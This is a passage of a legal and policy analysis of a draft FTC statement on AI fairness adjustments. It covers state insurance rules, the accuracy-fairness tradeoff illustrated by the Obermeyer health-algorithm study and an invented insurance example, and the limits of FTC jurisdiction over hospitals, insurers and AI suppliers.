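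The insurer first tests whether the score has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, or on customers in otherwise similar situations. Mayer Brown (2024) explains that the insurer can use data it already has or infer people's traits by accepted statistical methods, and that the Department doesn't expect it to collect more. If the insurer finds no sign of such an effect, the sequence ends.

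If an insurer finds a disparity, it needs a "legitimate, lawful, and fair explanation". For example, it might show that low scores predict early deaths among applicants with similar medical histories. Without an explanation, it has to modify how it uses the score.

An insurer with a good explanation still has to search for a less discriminatory alternative, and keep searching over time. If it finds, for example, that prescription records predict deaths about as well as credit scores do and reduce the approval gap from 8 points to 3, it should switch to them. If it finds no suitable alternative, it can keep using credit scores despite the gap.

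New York's approach is more favorable to accurate models than Colorado's proposed test was, because an insurer can defend a variable by showing that it predicts losses. The search for alternatives could still reduce accuracy, because an alternative has to meet the insurer's business needs reasonably well, which may not mean as well as the old variable. If the prescription records were slightly worse at predicting deaths, the insurer would have to decide whether its regulator would find that difference acceptable.

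The sequence resembles New Jersey's test for disparate impact, under which a patient who sues a hospital has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. New York instead requires the insurer to look for an alternative itself, even if nobody has complained. The New York letter is therefore the clearest case, among the insurance measures now in use, of a state asking companies to change a model that works.

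But the letter is guidance. Gaul and Potesky describe it as a statement of the Department's expectations, and the Department would have to base any penalty on an insurance law. Neither New York's letter nor the FTC's draft can bind an insurer by itself, but an insurer worried about both would probably give New York's more weight, because the Department licenses it and can examine its business.

### The NAIC model bulletin

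The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states, so no single national rule governs insurers' use of AI. The closest equivalent is a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted on 4 December 2023 for state regulators to issue in their own names.

NAIC (2026) lists 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI as of 1 May 2026. Adoption has slowed, with Hawaii the only addition since March 2025. It lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own insurance rules or guidance. No later count seems to be available, so the total could have grown by December.

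The expectations for insurers' models are much lighter under the NAIC bulletin than in New York. The bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance laws apply to decisions they make with AI, and is not itself a model law or regulation, according to JD Supra. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) says insurers are expected to have a written AI program covering governance, notice to consumers, risk management, suppliers and regulators' inquiries. Cole and colleagues suggest that future bulletins add guidance on measurable benchmarks and what insurers should disclose.

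An insurer could follow all of this without changing any prices. If it found unfair discrimination, it would have to fix it, but only because the state's insurance law already required it to. In most states, "unfair discrimination" still has its traditional meaning, which lets an insurer defend a price difference by showing a difference in risk.

Regulators may soon ask more of insurers. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is broadening a pilot program for evaluating how insurers use AI. Connecticut, which adopted the bulletin in February 2024, has proposed requiring ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026).

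### Which steps change a decision or a price

The table separates the steps that can alter a model's output from those that only measure or record it.

| Step | Effect on the output | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 21-169: ban on unfair discrimination | Must change if the gap exceeds what losses justify | In force |
| Regulation 10-1-1: inventory, oversight, annual report | None | In force for life, car and health insurers |
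| Regulation 10-1-1: remediation | Must change if an official test finds unfair discrimination by race | In force, but no official test exists |
| Colorado's proposed test: approval and premium gaps | None | Not adopted |
| Colorado's proposed test: remediation | Must change if an external variable fails | Not adopted |
| New York: test for an adverse effect | None | Guidance in use |
| New York: explanation | Should change if the insurer has none | Guidance in use |
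| New York: search for an alternative | Should change if a suitable one exists | Guidance in use |
| NAIC bulletin | None beyond what existing law requires | Adopted by 24 states and D.C. as of May |
| California: end to marital status in car insurance rates | Must remove the variable | Proposed |

Current measures let an insurer defend an accurate variable. In Colorado it can cite its losses, and in New York it can offer an explanation and show that it found no suitable alternative. An insurer that drops such a variable anyway may be acting out of caution, or because the evidence for the variable was weaker than it had assumed. The FTC would need the insurer's own test results to tell which.

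## When correcting bias lowers accuracy and when it raises it

Correcting a biased model makes it more accurate if the bias came from training it to predict the wrong thing. But if the model already predicts the right thing well, a correction can lower its accuracy by discarding useful information.

Correcting bias lowers accuracy in some models and raises it in others. The FTC's draft concentrates on the loss of accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote its warning that a company might "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'". The National Consumer Law Center (2026) replies that removing bias makes AI systems "more accurate, not less".

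### How the extra-care program went wrong

The extra-care example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019). The study describes a tool from the 2010s, so it can't show how current tools perform. But the researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to a commercial model's inputs and predictions, along with records of what happened to the patients.

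The program offered patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Each year the model gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

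Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model didn't use race. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next.

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their blood pressure, diabetes and kidney results were also worse.

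The two findings are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost correctly would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To see how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They compared a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

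No working model achieved the 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a hospital doesn't know when it fills the places.

### What happened when the researchers changed the target

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, holding back a third of it for testing. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race.

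The table covers the patients each model put in the top 3%. The middle columns give those patients' share of all the costs and chronic conditions in the test data, so a higher figure means a better prediction.

| What the model predicted | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
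| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target. Compared with the total-cost model, the model trained on chronic conditions captured about a quarter less of the spending but about 40% more of the illness. It also put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group. Switching to it would greatly improve accuracy for a hospital trying to find its sickest patients, but reduce accuracy for one trying to find its most expensive patients.

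Some hospitals might reasonably want the cost prediction. The program was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, still without using race. This version cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

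Doctors' judgment made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. If the hospital had filled the places at random from patients with the same scores, they would have made up 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that state rules may not work well if they rely mainly on a human reviewer to catch a model's bias.

### Medical formulas that include race

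Race wasn't an input in the extra-care program, but many medical formulas include it. Some recent decisions have removed race from these formulas, and others have kept it. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) counts at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean.

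But two societies refused to remove it from their calculators for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis. They concluded that the loss of accuracy would disproportionately affect underserved patients, and considered that unfair.

Removing race from a formula can introduce errors. Suppose women in one racial group break bones half as often as women in another who have the same age and bone density. A formula that ignores race will give both groups the same estimate, which will be too high for the first group and too low for the second. Some women will take drugs they don't need, and others will miss treatment they need.

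Lung function is a harder case because the formula compares a patient with what is normal for similar people. Taking race out means comparing a Black patient's lungs with everyone's instead of with those of other Black people. Researchers can check the accuracy of a fracture prediction by waiting to see who breaks a bone, but they can't determine in the same way which lung comparison is right.

A model can also be biased because it had too little data about some groups. The 21 state attorneys general cite a *New York Times* report from July 2026 about polygenic risk scores, which combine many small genetic differences to estimate a person's risk of disease. The scores were less accurate for patients who weren't white, because the training data was large but racially uniform. Adding data from other groups should make the scores more accurate for those groups, and it needn't make them less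 accurate for anyone else.

ZwillGen makes the same point with facial recognition. Early systems trained mostly on white men's faces worked well on white men and badly on many other people. According to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage that also reviews earlier research, Buolamwini and Gebru tested related software that guesses a person's gender from a photo and found error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

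An overall accuracy figure can hide such a gap. If darker-skinned women made up one in twenty of the test photos, and the error rate for everyone else was 1%, the software would still be correct for about 97% of the photos. A company could truthfully advertise that figure while selling a product that failed a third of the time for darker-skinned women.

ZwillGen says facial recognition now works equally well across demographic groups, but the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law cites a 2024 National Academies report as evidence that some systems are still less accurate for Black and Asian people and for women. Both agree that correcting unequal accuracy means reducing errors.

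### An insurer drops a variable that predicts claims

Cost was a poor stand-in for illness in the extra-care program, but an insurer setting a price wants to predict cost. In an invented example, a car insurer has 2,000 customers, 1,000 in each of two racial groups. Over the next year, 100 people in Group A and 200 in Group B will make a claim. The insurer's model predicts risk from driving record, mileage and credit, and the 300 customers with the highest predicted risk pay a higher price. Poor credit predicts claims in both groups and is more common in Group B.

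The insurer then removes credit from the model, refits it, and again charges the higher price to the 300 customers who look riskiest.

| | With credit | Without credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A:** customers flagged as high-risk | 100 | 130 |
| Flagged and made a claim | 60 | 55 |
| Flagged but made no claim | 40 | 75 |
| Made a claim but not flagged | 40 | 45 |
| **Group B:** customers flagged as high-risk | 200 | 170 |
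| Flagged and made a claim | 120 | 100 |
| Flagged but made no claim | 80 | 70 |
| Made a claim but not flagged | 80 | 100 |
| **Total errors** | **240** | **290** |

Without credit information, the model makes 50 more errors, and the share of customers it classifies correctly falls from 88% to 85.5%. In Group A, 35 more people pay the higher price without making a claim, while in Group B 10 fewer do. Another 25 people who will make a claim now pay the lower price, and the insurer has to recover the difference from all its customers.

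This is the kind of loss the FTC has in mind, but it isn't inevitable. If the insurer replaced credit with data on how often each customer brakes hard, for example, it might make no more errors than before.

Dropping credit also had a benefit that the total doesn't show: drivers who made no claim now faced almost the same risk of being overcharged in both groups. Before the change, 10% of these drivers in Group B paid the higher price, compared with 4.4% in Group A. Afterwards, the figures were 8.8% and 8.3%. But the share of flags that were right, which had been 60% in both groups, fell to 59% in Group B and 42% in Group A.

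### Why the insurer can't equalize everything

The insurer couldn't have avoided this by building its model more carefully. Four quantities describe how a model performs for a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who will make a claim.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do make a claim.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of claimants whom the model fails to flag.
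- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-claimants whom the model flags.

Any three of them determine the fourth:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula is only arithmetic on counts of people. Multiplying *p* by (1 − FNR) gives the claimants whom the model flags, as a share of the group. Multiplying that by the PPV term gives the share whom the model flags wrongly. A PPV of 0.6, for example, means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Dividing by (1 − *p*) then expresses the wrong flags as a share of the people who make no claim.

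The insurer's original model had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups. Only the base rates differed:

- Group A, with a base rate of 10%: (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 4.4%
- Group B, with a base rate of 20%: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 10%

Group B has twice as many claimants, so a model of the same quality produces twice as many correct flags and twice as many wrong ones. Group B also has only 800 non-claimants instead of 900, so the share of them wrongly flagged is slightly more than double.

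Suppose the insurer wants a false-positive rate of 4.4% in Group B too. If it keeps the PPV at 60%, the FNR has to rise to 73%, so the model misses nearly three-quarters of Group B's claimants. If it keeps the FNR at 40%, the PPV has to rise to 77%, so a flagged person in Group B is more likely to be a claimant than a flagged person in Group A. The second option would also require a better model for Group B, which the insurer may not have.

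*EQUITRIAGE* credits Chouldechova with proving that when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, these standards are incompatible except in special cases. One exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false-positive rate is zero in every group, but real underwriting models are far less accurate than that.

Asking for the most "accurate" model doesn't determine which standard to use. Suppose the insurer keeps credit but raises the cutoff for Group B, so that the model flags 112 people in that group instead of 200. Of these, 76 make a claim and 36 don't. The model now misses 124 claimants, so it makes 160 errors in Group B, the same number as before. The false-positive rate falls from 10% to 4.5%, about the same as in Group A, but the false-negative rate rises from 40% to 62%.

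The two versions are equally accurate by that count and treat people very differently. A careful driver in Group B would prefer the higher cutoff, and the insurer might prefer the lower one because it catches more claimants. (A separate cutoff for each race would be disparate treatment, so the insurer probably couldn't use it. The arithmetic is the same either way.)

*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes another standard, demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of every group. This is close to what the FTC means by balancing outcomes, and it can lower accuracy. A perfect model would flag 100 people in Group A and 200 in Group B. To flag 150 in each, it would have to flag 50 people in Group A who make no claim and miss 50 in Group B who do.

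Demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group, would make even a perfect model less accurate whenever base rates differ. Requiring equal error rates would not have this effect, because a perfect model makes no errors in either group. The FTC's argument is therefore much stronger if companies respond to state rules by equalizing the share of people they flag than if they equalize error rates.

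### How large the loss is in practice

Researchers sometimes describe the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness as a frontier, the set of models that can't improve on one without getting worse on the other. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) measures accuracy and fairness separately, and uses a care program like the one in the Obermeyer study as an example. Making a model fairer lowers its accuracy if it is already on the frontier, but a model that falls short of the frontier can become both fairer and more accurate. For a hospital that wants to find ill patients, the cost-based model fell well short of it.

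How much accuracy is lost by correcting bias depends on the model, and the dispute over the draft has produced little evidence on the question. The attorneys general point out that the FTC assumes a "loss of accuracy" without explaining why preventing discrimination would cause one. But they don't measure the effect either, and neither do the National Consumer Law Center or the Lawyers' Committee. The label experiment does measure a trade-off in health care, though its data is more than ten years old. The two medical societies that kept race in their calculators judged that removing it would lose too much accuracy.

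The FTC has little evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. According to Sayyed, the draft's main support for this claim is a single Fox News story from April 2026 about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC use its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand information from companies and find out whether they do. That would be a sensible step before finalizing the policy.

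Insurers would struggle to measure the loss even if they wanted to publish it. An insurer that rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have made a claim, so it can't count all of its false positives. This is called the "selective labels" problem. Insurers that charge risky customers more, like the one in the example, have better data because those customers still buy a policy.

Most insurers also have to estimate their customers' race, as Colorado's proposed test would have required. In its August statement, the FTC calls a common version of that method "dodgy" and cites criticism of its "high error rates for racial minorities". The criticism has some merit, because such errors can distort the measured gap between groups. But the same errors also make it harder for the FTC to show that closing the gap lowered accuracy for a particular group.

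### Where the FTC and its critics are right

The FTC is right that a gap between groups doesn't prove that a model has made a mistake. Its August statement quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote that racial imbalance can result from "any number of innocent private decisions". In the insurance example, Group B's higher rate of flags reflected a higher rate of claims, and removing credit made the predictions worse. However, the extra-care program had a gap that did come from a mistake, and the FTC's general warning about equity makes no allowance for cases like that.

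The attorneys general make the opposite mistake when they say that none of the adjustments companies make to comply with anti-discrimination law reduces accuracy. An insurer that gives up a good predictor will often make more errors. They are more convincing when they say that training data contains biases and that responsible companies correct for them to improve their products.

The National Consumer Law Center lists several ways that discrimination can get into a model: unrepresentative data, biased labels, a poor choice of outcome to predict, and patterns that don't hold in a new situation. These all cause errors, so fixing them should raise accuracy. The list fits health care well and covers the extra-care program exactly. But none of these problems arose in the invented insurance pool, where credit predicted claims in both groups.

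The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects "similarly situated" Black applicants. If the applicants are equally likely to pay their rent, correcting the system makes it more accurate, and it would be strange to call the correction deceptive. Cases are harder when the company and its critics disagree about whether the applicants are alike.

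The Committee also argues that automated systems can't reliably forecast human behavior, so the FTC is wrong to assume there is much accuracy to lose. The insurer's original model does look poor at predicting what individuals will do, since 40% of the people it flagged made no claim. But an insurer mainly needs its prices to be right on average, and a model can help with that even if it makes many individual errors. The argument is more persuasive when a hospital uses a score to decide whether a particular patient gets help.

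Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say accuracy is easy to understand in medical diagnosis, where developers have labeled data and a clear truth to check against. That may be true for a scan that either shows a tumor or doesn't. But the hospital selecting patients for extra care also had detailed records, and it still had to decide whether to look for patients who were ill or those whose care was expensive.

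Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to verifiable claims, such as that a system followed a stated constraint or avoided specified data. This could work well for hospitals and insurers. A hospital could check a supplier's claim that its tool predicts how many chronic conditions a patient will have next year, but not a bare promise of "accurate" results.

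## Which hospitals, insurers and AI suppliers the FTC can reach

The FTC can't apply Section 5 to everyone in health care and insurance. About three-quarters of US community hospitals are nonprofit or public, and the FTC Act probably doesn't cover most of them. The McCarran-Ferguson Act leaves most of what insurers do to the states. Companies that sell AI to hospitals and insurers usually have neither protection, so they are the most exposed to the draft's theory.

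### The profit test for hospitals

Section 5 lets the FTC act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". For this purpose, Congress defined a corporation as a company or association that carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members".

A hospital chain with shareholders clearly fits that definition, but most hospitals have no shareholders. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counts 5,121 community hospitals in fiscal year 2024, a category that leaves out federal and psychiatric hospitals. Of these, 2,984 (58%) were private nonprofits, 1,224 (24%) were for-profit, and 913 (18%) belonged to state or local governments.

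A nonprofit can fall under the FTC Act. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held this in the leading case, *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association paid no federal income tax and had about 19,000 dentists as members. The FTC accused it of stopping them from truthfully advertising their prices and quality. The association argued that the agency had no power over a nonprofit professional body.

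The Court disagreed because the association helped its members make money. Its for-profit subsidiaries offered them favorable insurance and loans, and it lobbied, went to court and ran marketing campaigns on their behalf. The Court set no minimum share of activity that must serve members' profits, but it required a "proximate relation to lucre". An association devoted only to professional education might fall outside the Act, even if better-trained dentists earn more.

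This reasoning doesn't help the FTC much against an ordinary nonprofit hospital. The hospital has no members, such as dentists, whose businesses it exists to support, and it keeps any surplus for its own work.

However, the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether the Act covers nonprofits that have annual surpluses, do a lot of business or compete with for-profit companies. Many nonprofit hospitals do all three, so the FTC could still argue that a large hospital system with a sizable surplus makes a "profit" under the Act.

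### How the FTC looks behind the nonprofit label

The FTC has its own test for whether it can reach a nonprofit, which follows an appeals court decision about a blood bank and an association of hospitals. MCAA (2024), a trade association for contractors, summarizes the test in a note on the FTC's 2024 rule against noncompete agreements. The agency looks at where an organization's income comes from, to see whether it really does business only for charitable purposes, and where the income goes, to see whether the organization or its members take a profit. Tax-exempt status counts in a hospital's favor but doesn't settle either question.

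A joint venture can fail this test even if a nonprofit hospital belongs to it. McDermott Will & Emery describe one made up of over 100 private physicians and one nonprofit hospital. The FTC took jurisdiction because the venture did business for the physicians, who were working for profit. If a similar venture bought or sold a triage model, the hospital's charitable status probably wouldn't protect the venture.

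When the FTC issued the noncompete rule, it accepted that it had no jurisdiction over genuine nonprofits, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). But it reserved the right to examine hospitals that "claim tax-exempt status". Reed Smith reports that the agency relied on an earlier opinion in which the court said Congress meant to include "so-called" nonprofits that are really profit-making businesses. A court later struck down the rule for other reasons, without testing the FTC's view of nonprofit hospitals.

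Public hospitals have a different defense in the state action doctrine, which shields some conduct by states from federal antitrust law. According to Mondaq, lawyers generally consider state and local government hospitals outside the FTC's jurisdiction because of this doctrine. It's less clear how the doctrine would apply to a claim of deception, since it grew out of competition cases. But a public hospital could also point out that it doesn't operate for profit.

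The present FTC has been willing to investigate health nonprofits. On 15 January 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information, to the World Professional Association for Transgender Health and the American Academy of Pediatrics about claims concerning treatment for minors with gender dysphoria. The transgender health association argued that the FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits like it, but Chairman Ferguson refused to withdraw the demand (*Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*).

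The Academy sued the FTC on 17 February. It argued that the agency had exceeded its authority by investigating a nonprofit's noncommercial speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission*. Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026) reports that, in a related case, a federal judge found in May that the FTC's demand to the Endocrine Society, another nonprofit, was likely retaliation for the society's guidelines.

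These disputes don't show that the FTC could win a deception case against a nonprofit hospital. An investigation is an early step, and all three organizations are professional bodies. The FTC can at least argue that they help their members earn money, as the dental association did, though the Academy says it doesn't sell or advertise medical services to patients. It would be harder to argue that a hospital helps members earn money.

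### Two hospitals with the same triage tool

Suppose a nonprofit hospital and a for-profit one in the same New Jersey town use the same triage tool, find that it underestimates how ill Black patients are, and adjust it themselves. State discrimination law applies to both, but the FTC probably can't act against the nonprofit, so the nonprofit mostly avoids the conflict between state and federal law.

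The FTC can reach the for-profit hospital but may be unlikely to target it. In the draft's official abstract, the FTC describes its subject as "companies that market artificial intelligence", and the hospital uses the tool without selling it. The FTC would have a better case against a hospital chain that advertised its AI symptom checker to the public as accurate but secretly steered the answers.

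### Why insurance mostly belongs to the states

A 1944 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on the states' power to regulate and tax insurance. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which affects the FTC in two ways.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act limits when the FTC can use Section 5 of the FTC Act in insurance. Since mid-1948, the FTC Act has applied to the business of insurance only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State law". Both houses of Congress first passed bills that would have exempted insurance from the FTC Act completely, but some House members objected, and this wording was the compromise.

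The McCarran-Ferguson Act also protects state insurance laws from federal ones. Courts may not read an act of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, unless the federal act "specifically relates" to that business. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) calls this "reverse preemption", because the state law can displace the federal one. Section 5 is a general ban on deception and doesn't specifically relate to insurance.

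An insurer can therefore cite the limit on Section 5 as a defense if the FTC takes action against it, and a state can cite the protection for its laws if someone argues that Section 5 overrides them.

### How much state regulation is enough

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. National Casualty Co.* (1958) shows how little a state has to do to keep the FTC from acting against insurers. The agency had ordered two health and accident insurers to stop running advertisements it considered false. Local agents handed out the advertisements, mostly in states that already banned deceptive insurance advertising.

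The FTC argued that a general ban was too "inchoate" to count as regulation until a state had filled in the details and applied it to real cases. The Court rejected this argument because each of the states had prohibited unfair insurance advertising and set up administrative enforcement. When the FTC brought its complaints, 36 states had adopted a model law on unfair insurance practices and eight others had very similar laws.

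The FTC might update its 1958 argument by saying that states don't regulate insurers that steer a model without telling customers, since no state insurance law seems to deal specifically with that practice. But if a state bans deceptive insurance practices in general and its insurance department can enforce the ban, *National Casualty* suggests that the FTC would lose.

The FTC did better two years later, in *FTC v. Travelers Health Association* (1960). Travelers was a Nebraska company that sold health insurance by mail to residents of every state. It was licensed only in Nebraska and Virginia and had no local agents. Nebraska prohibited its insurers from deceiving people "in any other state", and Travelers argued that this regulation deprived the FTC of jurisdiction.

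Justice Stewart wrote for the majority that one state couldn't take the FTC's protection away from residents of all the others. Only regulation by the state where the deception "is practiced and has its impact" displaces the FTC Act. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the customers' own states regulated Travelers effectively. Three justices dissented, arguing that Nebraska's supervision was enough.

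Whether the FTC can reach a modern insurer therefore depends on what the customer's state regulates. If a life insurer is licensed in Colorado and misleads a customer there, Colorado's law counts as state regulation. If the insurer sells online to people in a state where it has no license, and that state can't effectively enforce its law against the company, the FTC has a better chance of reaching it.

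### When an insurer isn't doing insurance

The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects the business of insurance, which isn't the same as everything an insurance company does. JD Supra's *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson* gives three criteria from *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno*, a Supreme Court decision from 1982:

1. Does the practice transfer or spread a policyholder's risk?
2. Is it an integral part of the relationship between the insurer and the policyholder?
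3. Is it limited to companies within the insurance industry?

No single answer decides the matter. Courts have generally treated underwriting, setting rates and handling claims as the business of insurance, but have often excluded mergers, employment practices and deals with outside suppliers of ordinary goods and services. If an insurer sold a hiring tool to other companies and lied about how it worked, the FTC could probably bring a case.

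JD Supra also lists marketing practices as outside the business of insurance, even though the insurers won *National Casualty*, which was about advertising. The list probably comes from antitrust cases, where courts read the exemption narrowly. *National Casualty* is the closer precedent for a deception case over an insurer's own advertisements for its policies.

Suppose a Colorado life insurer drops a credit-based score from its underwriting model because it worries about the state's SB 21-169. It doesn't tell applicants, and some of them pay more. Choosing and pricing risks is the core of the insurer's business, and Colorado regulates unfair discrimination in that activity. So the FTC probably couldn't use Section 5 against the insurer, and it couldn't easily argue that Section 5 overrides SB 21-169.

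The same protection probably doesn't extend to Colorado's AI Act, the law the draft names. The Act's rules cover employers, landlords and schools as well as insurers, so it's hard to call the whole Act an insurance law. Colorado could argue that the parts about underwriting regulate insurance, but it would have a much stronger argument for SB 21-169.

Insurance regulators and legislators have defended this arrangement since before the draft appeared. On 19 April, NCOIL, a national group of state insurance legislators, invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act in its *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) took the same position for the NAIC in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*. Both groups have an interest in keeping their power, but the statute and the cases mostly support them.

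Law360's *What Trump order limiting state AI regs means for insurers* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the executive order that led to the draft, and identified Congress as the real threat to state insurance laws. Those laws would lose this protection against a federal AI law that specifically relates to insurance, but an executive order or an FTC policy statement can't remove it.

The FTC would also struggle to collect evidence about insurers. Section 6 of the FTC Act, which Sayyed suggested the agency use to find out whether companies distort their models, mostly excludes the business of insurance. The FTC can study the industry only if a majority of the responsible committee in the House or Senate asks it to.

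### Why suppliers are the most exposed

The three *Pireno* criteria make it difficult for a company that sells an underwriting model to share its customer's protection. One example is a supplier that sells a life insurer a score that predicts early death.

The insurer takes on the policyholder's risk. The supplier collects a fee and pays nothing when someone dies, so it doesn't transfer or spread the risk itself. The supplier has a better argument on the second criterion, because its score can determine whether an applicant gets a policy and at what price. But it has no contract with the applicant, who may not know it exists. It has a weak case on the third criterion because it is a software company, unless perhaps the state licenses and supervises it as part of the insurance industry.

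The facts of *Pireno* are also unhelpful to suppliers. An insurer asked a committee of chiropractors to advise whether treatments were necessary and charges reasonable. The Supreme Court held that this arrangement wasn't the business of insurance, partly because the policyholder's risk had already passed to the insurer and the chiropractors were outside the insurance industry. A company that sells utilization review software does a similar job today.

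More importantly, the FTC would accuse the supplier of misleading its customers about its software. Selling software is a different activity from selling insurance, even when the buyer is an insurer. The supplier's best reply is that underwriting is central to an insurer's business, and that a state which regulates an underwriting score has regulated this part of the business. That argument has some chance, but a court would have to extend the exemption well beyond the company that issues the policy.

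Suppliers to hospitals have an even weaker argument that the FTC Act doesn't cover them. Most are for-profit companies, and selling to a nonprofit doesn't change that. A university or charity that developed a model and gave it away might fall outside the Act, but a for-profit company it set up to sell the model wouldn't.

Suppliers are also the most likely to have done what the FTC objects to, because they design the models and advertise their accuracy. Some face state liability for biased models, for example under section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's AI Act.

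The FTC can also affect hospitals and insurers that it can't sue by acting against their AI suppliers. Suppose the agency obtained an order that stopped a supplier from adjusting its models to narrow racial gaps. A nonprofit hospital would still have its duties under state law, and might have to find another supplier or build its own model. An insurer or its state could object that the order impaired a state insurance law by preventing an adjustment that the law required. That objection would be much weaker if the order only made the supplier disclose its adjustments, because the insurer could still get them.

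### What the comments on the draft left out

Two of the comments that attack the FTC's authority don't mention the limits set by the McCarran-Ferguson Act and the exclusion of nonprofits. In one, the Massachusetts Attorney General and 20 colleagues argue that the FTC can't preempt state law through a policy statement. In the other, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls the draft a "legally unsupported attempt" to expand the agency's powers. Others may have raised these limits.

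The omission makes some sense because both comments focus on AI companies and the draft's general effect on state law. But an insurance department could make a narrower and probably stronger argument than either comment. It would only have to show that the FTC is trying to override a state insurance law, whether or not the agency is right about AI or deception.

A company that sells a health chatbot to the public has none of these defenses. It markets its own product, usually for profit, and its users rely directly on the answers. *FTC Probing OpenAI, Anthropic Over Product Safety Concerns* (Nylen, 2026) reported in October that the agency was already scrutinizing leading AI companies over the safety of their products. That inquiry concerns the same kind of company, though not the draft's theory. If a nonprofit hospital ran the chatbot itself, the profit test would matter again.

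| Actor | Can the FTC use Section 5 against it? | Main reason | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit hospital | Probably not | It doesn't operate for its own or its members' profit | Whether a surplus, or competition with for-profit hospitals, could bring it under the Act |
| For-profit hospital chain | Yes | It operates for profit | Whether the draft's theory fits a hospital that uses AI but doesn't sell it |
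| Life insurer | Probably not for underwriting and pricing | State law regulates this business | How far the protection covers its other activities, or sales in states where it has no license |
| Underwriting-model supplier | Probably yes | It sells software for profit and takes on no insurance risk | Whether a court would treat its scores as part of the business of insurance |
| Consumer health chatbot | Yes, if a for-profit company sells it | The company markets it directly to the public | Whether undisclosed steering is deceptive in a particular case |

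## What users would have to be told

Under the FTC's draft, a company may adjust an AI system to satisfy a state fairness rule if it warns users well enough to change what they expect. Such a warning is practical for a chatbot, because the people who rely on its answers read them on a screen the company controls. It is much less practical for a model that ranks patients or prices insurance, because the people affected may never see the model, and the organization that bought it may have asked for the adjustment.

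### The draft's disclosure standard

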